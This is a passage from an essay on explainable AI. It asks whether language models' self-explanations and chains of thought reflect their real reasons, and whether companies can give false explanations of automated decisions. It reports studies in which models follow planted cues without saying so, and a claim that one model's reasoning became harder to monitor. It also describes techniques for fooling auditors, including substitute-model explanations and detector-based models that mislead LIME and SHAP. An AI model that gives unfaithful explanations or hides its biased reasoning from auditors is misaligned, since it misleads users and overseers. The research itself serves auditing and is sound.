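The best reply is that tests can do more than count correct predictions. The income and postcode explanations give different predictions for eight of the 100 applicants, and the income explanation is wrong about all eight. A researcher who tested only those eight would reject the income explanation. A successful test supports an explanation against rivals that predicted a different result, which is also what Schupbach's conditions require. Claims about mechanisms yield many such predictions because they imply what will happen when someone changes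 a particular part. Researchers can change any part of a network and rerun it as often as they like, which someone studying tracks or tumours cannot do.

This reply does not guarantee that only one explanation will survive. Nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish two mechanisms. Preferring the simpler explanation does not always help, because two explanations may be equally simple mirror images of each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers in this position report all the surviving explanations instead of picking one.

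Whether people need to test further depends on what they want to know. If every surviving explanation implies that the applicant would not get a loan by paying off her debt, she can rely on that without knowing which explanation is true. Someone who believes the network follows one particular procedure and wants to identify it needs evidence that rules out the other explanations.

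## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

Researchers use the term "self-explanation" for a language model's reply when asked why it gave an answer. A self-explanation is a kind of testimony. People usually trust testimony because the speaker is probably honest and well informed, but this reason may not hold for a language model, because nobody knows how much access it has to its own workings.

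Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model, which reads an application and writes "refuse". When the bank asks why, the model writes that the applicant's income is too low. This sentence is a second fact that needs explaining. Perhaps the low income led to the refusal and the sentence reflects this. Or perhaps people usually mention a low income when they refuse a loan, and the model has learned to write the same thing. The sentence supports the first explanation only if it would have been less likely under the second.

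### Reasoning before an answer and explanation after it

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time and calculates each piece from all the text before it. If it writes some reasoning before its answer, the answer can depend on that reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. If it answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer, though it may still be accurate.

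A chain of thought can leave out something else that influenced the model's answer, and the model might have given the same answer without the chain of thought. It may therefore not be a better guide to why the model gave its answer than an explanation written afterwards. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by measuring how often a reader who relied on an explanation correctly inferred the model's answers to related questions. They expected chains of thought to do better but found no clear difference. For GPT-4 on yes/no questions about general knowledge, the figure was 81.1% with a chain of thought and 83.9% with a later explanation. When the task was to choose the better of two replies to a post, the figures were 93.0% and 91.5%.

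Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, obtained a similar result with a different measure. They recorded how much more accurately a second language model predicted the first one's answers after receiving an explanation. With a weaker predictor, accuracy rose by an average of 30.2 percentage points for chains of thought and 31.5 for later explanations. With a stronger predictor, it rose by 14.9 and 15.6 points. In these experiments, chains of thought did not describe how the model answers any better than later explanations did, even though only a chain of thought can influence the answer.

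Developers also read chains of thought for signs that a model is doing something it should not. In September 2026, OpenAI stated in *Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra* that this model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### The argument that self-explanations are no evidence

Some researchers think that self-explanations reveal nothing about why a model gave its answer. Their argument goes roughly like this:

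1. A language model writes a self-explanation as it writes any other text, by producing likely words, and does not inspect how it reached the answer.
2. Its training rewarded explanations that people find convincing, whether or not they were true of the model.
3. The self-explanation would therefore read the same if it were false.
4. A statement that would read the same if it were false is no evidence that it is true.

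The last step is correct because the likelihood ratio would be 1, so the argument depends on whether self-explanations would read the same if they were false.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, defends the claim about likely words. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again on a longer text. It does not calculate the explanation from how the model behaves, as methods such as LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers. Sarkar argues that if information about how the model computed its answer is not available when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are presented as describing.

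One of his examples is a New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had cited was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that legal databases contained it, but the case did not exist. Although his question was about the law rather than the model, the lawyer treated a second output from the same source as an independent test of the first. Anyone who asks a model to explain its own answer can make the same mistake.

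*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues that models learn to give very convincing explanations "with no regard for faithfulness" because developers train them on people's judgements of what an explanation should look like. These people do not know how the model works, so they cannot tell whether an explanation accurately describes it.

The same paper also points out a weakness in the claim about likely words. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so the model could in principle draw on whatever produced the answer when it writes the explanation. Sarkar's conclusion holds only if the model cannot do this, and the fact that it writes likely words does not show that it cannot. If training has made a model refuse applicants from certain postcodes, it may also have made the model more likely to give the postcode as the reason.

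### Models with known decision weights

Researchers can most easily check whether a model can report its reasons when they have chosen those reasons themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) set the reasons by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, and each character gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character then chose the option with the higher score:

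score = weight₁ × attribute₁ + … + weight₅ × attribute₅

Suppose that Macbeth considers only two attributes, each ranging from 0 to 1, and gives natural light a weight of 80 and size a weight of −40. A flat with 0.9 for light and 0.5 for size scores 72 − 20 = 52. A flat with 0.6 for light and 0.2 for size scores 48 − 8 = 40, so he chooses the first.

Plunkett and colleagues trained each model on 50 choices by each character, and the examples never included the weights. They then had the models make new choices as each character, and estimated from these choices which weights the models were using. The estimates correlated closely with the intended weights, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models had to answer without stating a choice, so they could not work out the weights from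 choices they had just made.

The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense about flats and refrigerators cannot account for this, because the weights were random and Macbeth was as likely to prefer dark, cramped flats as bright, spacious ones. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not been trained on the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

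These reports would have been different if the weights had been different, so at least some self-explanations depend on the facts they describe. However, with a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the actual ones (0.54²). Relying on a single reported weight could easily mislead someone.

Training made the models' reports more accurate. After training on the correct weights for half of the characters, they reported the weights for the other half with correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. The same kind of training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been taught, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense may have contributed to the results for the new characters, since a model's untrained choices and its reports could both follow what people generally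 like. When people report their own weights, the best correlation researchers have found is about 0.8.

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models were introspecting. The fine-tuning may have created two separate tendencies, to choose by certain weights and to report those weights, with the reports not depending on the process that made the choices. The training would then be a common cause of both, like the gene that Fisher proposed as a cause of both smoking and cancer. The reports would still be evidence about the weights, but people would have less reason to trust self-explanations elsewhere, since ordinary training may create one tendency without the other.

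### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Some training rewards explanations for being convincing. In *Anchored Alignment for Self-Explanations Enhancement*, Villa-Arenas, Nizamoglu and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Llama 3 to write better explanations of its answers to multiple-choice questions. The original version of the model graded the explanations for logical coherence, clarity, relevance, depth of argument and factual accuracy, but not for faithfulness. If the model in training answered a question wrongly every time, the researchers gave the original version the right answer, asked it to argue for that answer, and trained the model to imitate the argument. This may teach a model to argue well, but it cannot teach the model to describe how it reached its wrong answers.

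Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations were, and compared the ratings with how well each explanation predicted the model's other answers. The correlation was about 0.02. Careless rating does not explain this result, because the raters' scores correlated with each other at almost 0.4. A reader therefore learns almost nothing about an explanation's accuracy from how convincing it is. But if the two are unrelated, training a model to give more convincing explanations should not make them less accurate either.

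Researchers need a separate measure of faithfulness to find out whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) proposed one in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that anyone who can use the model can apply. In their example, a model rejects a biology graduate for a job as a software engineer. The user asks it to change a few words of the CV so that it would accept the candidate, and the model replaces the biology degree with one in computer science. The user then submits the edited CV in a new conversation, since in the old one the model might change its answer only because the user had just asked for an edit with that effect. If the model accepts the edited CV, the self-explanation passes.

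They also asked models to list or black out the words they needed for an answer, then checked whether the models could still answer without them. The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. For the largest Llama 2 model, edits worked only for film reviews, and lists of words worked only for two of the other three tasks.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) applied the same kind of test to ten models with between one billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The models had to edit film reviews, or pairs of sentences, so that their own classification of the text would change. The share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Part of this increase may have little to do with self-knowledge. Anyone who can read English can make a positive review negative,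 so a large model may succeed because it edits and classifies reviews much as people do.

One set of instructions told the models to identify the main reason for their classification, then edit the words that expressed it. This made the edits smaller and brought them closer to the words human readers had marked as important. But the edits changed the models' own classifications less often. In this case, making the explanations look better did make them less faithful, although the cause was an instruction, not training.

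Some evidence also suggests that training can help. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested copies of Olmo 3 saved at different stages of its development. Their results suggest that its explanations may have become more faithful during the later stages, when developers turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. This training has many aims besides making explanations convincing, so it is hard to say which part helped.

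### Planted cues

A self-explanation can also mislead by omission. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model repeatedly answers A without the remark and B with it, the remark must have made the difference. The researchers then check whether the explanation mentions the remark or only gives other reasons for B.

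Miles Turpin and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Researchers at Anthropic ran others in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using models trained to write long chains of thought. Both groups found that models often followed a cue without mentioning it. In these cases, the explanations read much as they would have if the model had chosen B on its merits, as the sceptical argument predicts.

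When a cue has changed the answer, leaving it out usually tells us more about a model's reliability than mentioning it does. Suppose that a model whose explanations are reliable would mention such a cue 95% of the time. A model whose explanations are unreliable might still mention it 40% of the time, because the remark is in the question and people often comment on such remarks. The likelihood ratios for reliability are then:

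cue mentioned: 0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4  
cue not mentioned: 0.05 / 0.60 ≈ 0.083, or 1 to 12

Someone who initially thought the model was equally likely to be reliable or unreliable would put the probability that it is reliable at about 0.70 after it mentions the cue and 0.08 after it omits it. A mention is weaker evidence than an omission because both kinds of model can easily produce one. This depends on unreliable models mentioning cues 40% of the time. If they almost never did, a mention would be strong evidence of reliability.

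Tests that use planted cues have two limitations. Mayne and colleagues point out that they work only on models that follow the cues, which newer models do less often. A model may therefore stop failing the test because it ignores the cues, even if its explanations are no more faithful than before. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no workable test designed specifically for the faithfulness of reasoning. Plunkett and colleagues mention the second limitation, that these experiments show what models report without being asked, not what they could report if asked about a particular influence.

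### Predicting a model from its self-explanations

Researchers have also tested whether self-explanations help anyone predict the model's other answers, a property called simulatability. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people in Muslim countries do not commonly eat pork. But when the researchers asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no.

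Across all the yes/no questions, readers' inferences were correct about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues also made the models explain answers they had rejected. The readers' accuracy then fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so explanations of the models' own answers contained information that explanations of the rejected answers lacked. But the rejected answers were all wrong, and defending them probably required false statements that the models would contradict elsewhere. The comparison therefore does not show that readers could detect a false explanation of a correct answer.

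The 80% figure also lacks a comparison with readers who saw no explanation. Hong and Roth made this comparison and found that explanations helped both people and language models. But the 30-point improvement for their weaker predictor may be partly an artefact. Without explanations, the predictor was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of yes/no question, which is worse than chance, probably because it could decline to guess and the researchers counted that as a failure. An explanation could then raise the score just by making the predictor guess more often.

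Mayne and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the most capable at the time. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, employees who might resign, and moral dilemmas. The cases in a pair differed in no more than two features, for example a patient's age and cholesterol level. A model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure was the share of mistakes that the explanations corrected:

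gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or one-third. The gains for all 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Accuracy itself rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

No explanation could have produced a gain of 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that a perfect predictor would have achieved a gain of 78%, but the actual gain was 36%. Most of the remaining mistakes must therefore be due to the explanations or to how the predictors used them.

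These gains do not prove that the explanations describe the real reasons, since blaming low incomes also helped to predict refusals that depended on postcodes. Any sensible remarks about heart disease might help in the same way. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
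|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were more helpful than those from other families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The consistent difference is evidence against the view that a self-explanation is only what anyone would write about such a case. But the other families' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so an outsider who knows the case and the answer can supply most of what makes a self-explanation useful. Even the remaining tenth need not come from introspection. If a model has unusual beliefs about heart disease, they will affect both its diagnoses and its explanations, even if it doesn't examine how it reached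 a diagnosis.

### Good evidence on average and poor evidence in one case

Explanations can improve predictions on average even when some of them are very bad. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading it. Between about 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. In one of the moral dilemmas, a vehicle would kill four men if it carried on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so that principle cannot explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation in the same dilemma.

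The average gain for the moral dilemmas was only 6%, compared with 43% for a dataset on diabetes. The results mostly do not support the idea that explanations are worst when the real reason is one that people would disapprove of. For example, when the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were more often highly misleading if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race.

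The loan example shows how the same source can provide good evidence on average and none in a particular case. Suppose that the bank's language model refuses 50% of its unsuccessful applicants because of their income, 37.5% because of their debts and 12.5% because of their postcode. If the reason is income or debt, the letter usually gives the right one. But the letters never mention postcodes and usually blame income instead. The probability that a letter blames income is then:

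if income was the reason: 0.90  
if debt was the reason: 0.10  
if the postcode was the reason: 0.90

Among applicants whose income was not the reason, three-quarters had too much debt and one-quarter had the wrong postcode. The probability that their letters cite income is therefore 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.30 = 3. If we know nothing else about an applicant, a letter that cites income raises the probability that income was the reason from 0.50 to 0.75.

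The same letter raises the probability that the postcode was the reason from 0.125 to about 0.19. It makes debt a less likely reason, but it leaves the odds of income to postcode at 4 to 1 because the letter was equally likely whether the reason was income or postcode. An applicant who has no debts already knows that debt was not the reason, so she learns nothing from the letter. If the bank runs the model again with only her postcode changed, the result can help distinguish between income and postcode.

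## Who can check an explanation

The bank can test the explanation in its letter by rerunning the model, but the applicant cannot, and she may have no way to find out whether the bank has done so.

### The applicant, the auditor and the developer

What people can find out about a refusal depends on their access to the model:

| Person | What she can do | What she can discover | What she may miss |
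|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | compare the letter with her own circumstances | a reason that is untrue of her, such as a low income when she earns a lot | a reason that is true of her but made no difference to the model |
| Auditor with query access | run the model on applications of her choice | a stated reason that makes no difference | a model that behaves differently during an audit |
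| Developer | read the parameters, change parts of the model and look up its records | a second model that the bank uses only for explanations | which of several mechanisms that fit the evidence is the real one |

The auditor also has to trust that the model she queries is the one the bank uses to decide on real loans. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a bank with a confidential model can use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or replace the model after an audit.

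The developer has the best evidence but works for the bank, which may not want the applicant to know the real reason. If the model discriminates against her, a true explanation could help her prove it in court, so the bank has an incentive to send a reason she cannot contest.

### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that explains its model's decisions to a nightclub bouncer. The bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour. This is illegal, so he instead tells one man that the club does not allow white shoes. The man is wearing white shoes and standing outside the club, so the reason fits everything he can see.

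If a bouncer turns a man away and says it is because of his white shoes, the man would need to know whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes to check that explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan require an explanation to hold in general, so that whenever the stated reason is present, the decision is the same. This resembles Hempel's demand for a law. The man can observe only that the reason and the decision occurred together once.

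A company can produce false explanations of this kind automatically:

1. Its real model, which uses a forbidden feature such as race, decides on the application.
2. The company constructs a substitute model that ignores the forbidden feature but gives this applicant the same decision.
3. It explains the substitute's decision and sends her that explanation with the real decision.

Le Merrer and Trédan call this the public relations attack, and they prove that a suitable substitute model always exists. One such model refuses this applicant and approves everybody else. Being singled out would not satisfy her as an explanation, but there are many other substitutes. Each model that refuses her without using the forbidden features can be paired with one that has all its outputs reversed and so approves her. Exactly half of the models that don't use those features therefore produce the refusal the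 company needs.

In one of their examples, a club's rules form a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a decision. The club turns away a disguised guest of 62 but admits a disguised guest of 49. To hide the role of age, it deletes the question about age and keeps the branch the older guest followed. The shortened tree turns him away for wearing a disguise, which he is, and doesn't mention his age.

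The guest would receive the same explanation from a club that really did turn away everyone in disguise, so he cannot tell from his own case which kind of club this is. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no one can detect the attack from a single decision and its explanation. The guest need not disbelieve the explanation, since he may have other grounds for trusting the club, such as its reputation, but the explanation does not add to them.

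### How several decisions can expose a false reason

A company that invents a new substitute explanation for each applicant may contradict itself. If a man is told he can't come in because of his white shoes, and then sees somebody else in white shoes walk in, he knows that the shoes alone were not the reason.

Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two inputs that agree on every permitted feature but receive different decisions. One such pair proves that the model uses a forbidden feature, since a model that used only permitted features would treat both inputs alike. Every model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one incoherent pair, because otherwise the feature would never change a decision. Someone who tried every possible input to such a model would therefore find one.

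Nobody can try every input to a realistic model, so Le Merrer and Trédan estimated how long a random search would take. They trained 30 neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers with 24 features each, and treated four features as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combination of sex and marital status. They then replaced customers' forbidden features with those of other customers. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases when they replaced all four, and in 0.27% when they replaced only sex and marital status.

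If each pair independently has a 4.25% chance of exposing the model, the probability that none of *n* pairs exposes it is 0.9575ⁿ. This falls below 1% at 107 pairs. If the chance is 0.27%, it takes 1,704 pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher figures, 160 and 2,555, but even the lower ones are more than an ordinary customer could manage. The company could also limit the number of queries or block anyone who sends suspicious ones.

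However, these networks had learned to use the forbidden features only a little. Heavier discrimination is easier to expose, as Le Merrer and Trédan show with a thought experiment. Suppose a bank approves 60% of men and 30% of otherwise identical women, and never approves a woman whose male counterpart it would refuse. A matched man and woman will then receive different decisions 30% of the time. The probability that 13 such pairs all fail to expose the bank is 0.7¹³, just under 1%.

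The search also requires knowing which features the model uses. Two applicants who look identical may differ in something that only the bank has recorded, and the bank can cite that difference. Le Merrer and Trédan mention a study that found up to 893 features in Facebook's system for choosing advertisements. If the bank changed its model between the two decisions, the pair also proves nothing about either version.

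Specific explanations are also easier to check. If the bank tells an applicant that her income was too low, then approves somebody who earns less, it can reply that he asked for a smaller loan. If it had told her that it refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000, approving one applicant who earns £25,000 would prove that false.

Applicants who cannot search for incoherent pairs alone may be able to do so together. Associations that investigate discrimination send several people who differ only in the suspected feature to the same club. Researchers used 43 Uber accounts to study how the company raised its prices at busy times. However, people who share their decisions give up some privacy. A search that finds no incoherent pair also does not prove that none exist.

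### Models built to mislead LIME and SHAP

An auditor does not have to rely on the bank's explanation, because she can query the model and calculate her own with LIME or SHAP. But *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a company can build a model that misleads both methods.

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of an application, and many of these copies are unlike any real application. One might describe a 19-year-old who has spent 30 years in her present job. A company can train a detector to distinguish real applications from altered ones, and then combine it with two rules:

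if the application looks real: use the biased rule  
if it looks altered: use a harmless rule

Real applicants then receive biased decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the harmless rule.

Slack and colleagues tried this with data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. On real inputs, their biased rules used only race for the defendants and communities, and only gender for the loan applicants. The harmless rule for the loans used the size of the repayments relative to income. The researchers report that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any of the cases they tested.

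*Fooling LIME and SHAP* has prompted work on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), but an auditor can also use tests that do not depend on unrealistic inputs. She can compare the refusal rates of real men and women, which will clearly differ if a rule refuses every woman. She can then change only the gender on a real application to check whether gender itself is the reason. The altered application will usually look ordinary, so it should be hard for the detector to distinguish from a real one.

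A developer who read the program would find the detector. She might have more trouble if the bank had instead trained a single neural network to behave the same way, because the network might have no separate part that corresponds to the detector.

### Checking the answer and checking the reason

A loan officer's problem differs from the applicant's. She wants to know whether the model's recommendation is right, and the model's reason interests her only if it helps her decide. Fok and Weld (2023) claim in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people in her position only to the extent that the explanations let them verify the model's answer. By "help", they mean that the person and the model together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

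In their main example, a person has to say whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and an AI model answers that it does. Without an explanation, she must either trust the model or solve the maze herself. If the model draws a route, she can follow it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the model's answer but can't refute it, because another route may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

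When people can check answers this easily, even a bad model is useful. Suppose that someone identifies 80% of pictures correctly and a model identifies only 10%, but she can always tell when the model is right. She accepts its correct answers and deals with the other pictures herself, so her accuracy rises to:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

Explanations that show which parts of the input mattered rarely let the reader check the model's answer. Fok and Weld describe a model that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlighting may accurately show what the model relied on, but the classification is wrong, because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. By contrast, if a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer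 at once.

Fok and Weld support their claim with 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanations did not enable verification in 24 of them, including one about lending. In 21 of the 24, people with explanations did not achieve complementary performance. In the other three, people with explanations achieved it, but so did people who received only the model's answers and confidence. Explanations led to complementary performance in all five tasks where they did enable verification, such as solving mazes and answering trivia questions.

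The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification after the results had been published, and they could have unintentionally classified them in a way that suited their theory. A new experiment would be a better test, and they suggest one in which people judge which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They predict that drawing the route to one exit will not help people, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit will. I would not be surprised if even three routes failed to help, since it is hard to see at a glance that no shorter route exists.

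No explanation could allow more than a partial check for a loan, because whether someone repays depends partly on what happens to her later. One applicant may repay while another with an identical form does not.

Checking that an answer is right is also different from checking that the model reached it for the stated reason. The drawn route proves that the maze has a solution, but the model may have found the route by searching or by recognising a maze from its training data. Fok and Weld accept this, but argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets people verify the answer. This is reasonable for someone solving mazes, but the refused applicant wants to know what the model based its decision on. An auditor could establish that this was her postcode without learning whether she would have repaid the loan.

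The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Its principle of explanation accuracy requires an explanation to correctly reflect why the system produced its output or how the system works. An explanation can meet this requirement even if the output is wrong.

### What EU law requires

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good.

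An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not given the woman the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. A second court, in Vienna, then had to decide what the agency must do. It appointed an expert, who thought that the woman should receive the data used, the formula and the values the agency had assigned to her. To let her verify these, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With such a list, she could have looked for people whom the agency had treated differently from her for no permitted reason.

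The Vienna court worried that companies could send false information if recipients had no way to verify it. It asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can check its accuracy. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice answered that the recipient has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the recipient must be able to understand which of their data the agency used and how.

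The Court did not require the explanation to include enough information for her to verify it. It mentioned her right to check that her personal data are correct, but that check would reveal errors such as a wrong date of birth and would not show that the reason she was given was false. The words "actually applied" prohibit the public relations attack, because the company never applied the substitute model to anyone. But an applicant who received a clear, concise and false explanation could not tell that the company had broken the law.

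The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. She could test such an explanation. If a bank tells her that an extra £5,000 of income would have led to an approval, she can apply again once she earns it. A second refusal would count against the explanation, unless her other circumstances or the bank's model had changed.

Public authorities are better placed to check. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access in such cases. Under the GDPR, supervisory authorities can also demand any information they need for their work. An authority could therefore compare an explanation with the company's records, though the applicant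 depends on the authority having the time and expertise to do so.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates a further right to an explanation where other EU law does not already provide one. It covers decisions that seriously affect someone and rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 too gives the recipient no way to verify what she is told.

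### Cryptographic proofs of explanations

Yadav and colleagues propose a system, ExpProof, that lets an applicant check part of an explanation herself while the bank keeps its model secret. It combines two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a string of characters that the bank calculates from the model's weights and publishes. Nobody can read the weights from the string, and the bank cannot swap them for others later. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation on secret numbers is correct without revealing anything else about them. A bank that cheated would have only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passed.

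The procedure is as follows:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model and to a secret random number.
2. The applicant submits her application with a random number of her own.
3. The bank combines the two random numbers to generate the altered copies that LIME needs, so neither side can choose convenient ones.
4. The bank sends her the decision, the LIME explanation and a proof.
5. Her computer checks the proof against the published commitment.

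Proving every step of LIME would be slow, so Yadav and colleagues have the bank prove only that the weighted sum it found is very close to the one that best fits the model's outputs. This takes much less work because, as with the drawn route in the maze, the bank does not have to prove how it searched.

Tests of ExpProof used three datasets about income and credit. With standard LIME and small neural networks (two layers of 16 units), the bank needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant's check took about 0.12 seconds. Proofs for a large language model would require far more calculation.

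ExpProof prevents the public relations attack, because an explanation of a substitute model would not match the commitment. The applicant does not need to send hundreds of queries or find other applicants to compare herself with. If the bank has committed to its LIME settings or made them public, it also cannot try different settings until one produces a harmless explanation.

But the proof shows only that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model. The explanation can still be unfaithful, because LIME's weighted sum may fit the model badly, as it did for the model that refused applicants with high debt or a listed postcode.

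As Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, a bank could also train a model to make biased decisions while producing innocuous explanations, by penalising it during training whenever its explanations revealed the bias. The bank could then commit to this model and prove that each misleading explanation was correctly computed. Preventing this would require the bank to prove how it had trained the model as well. Cryptographers have developed proofs of training, but ExpProof does not include one, and somebody would still have to examine the training procedure and decide whether it was acceptable.
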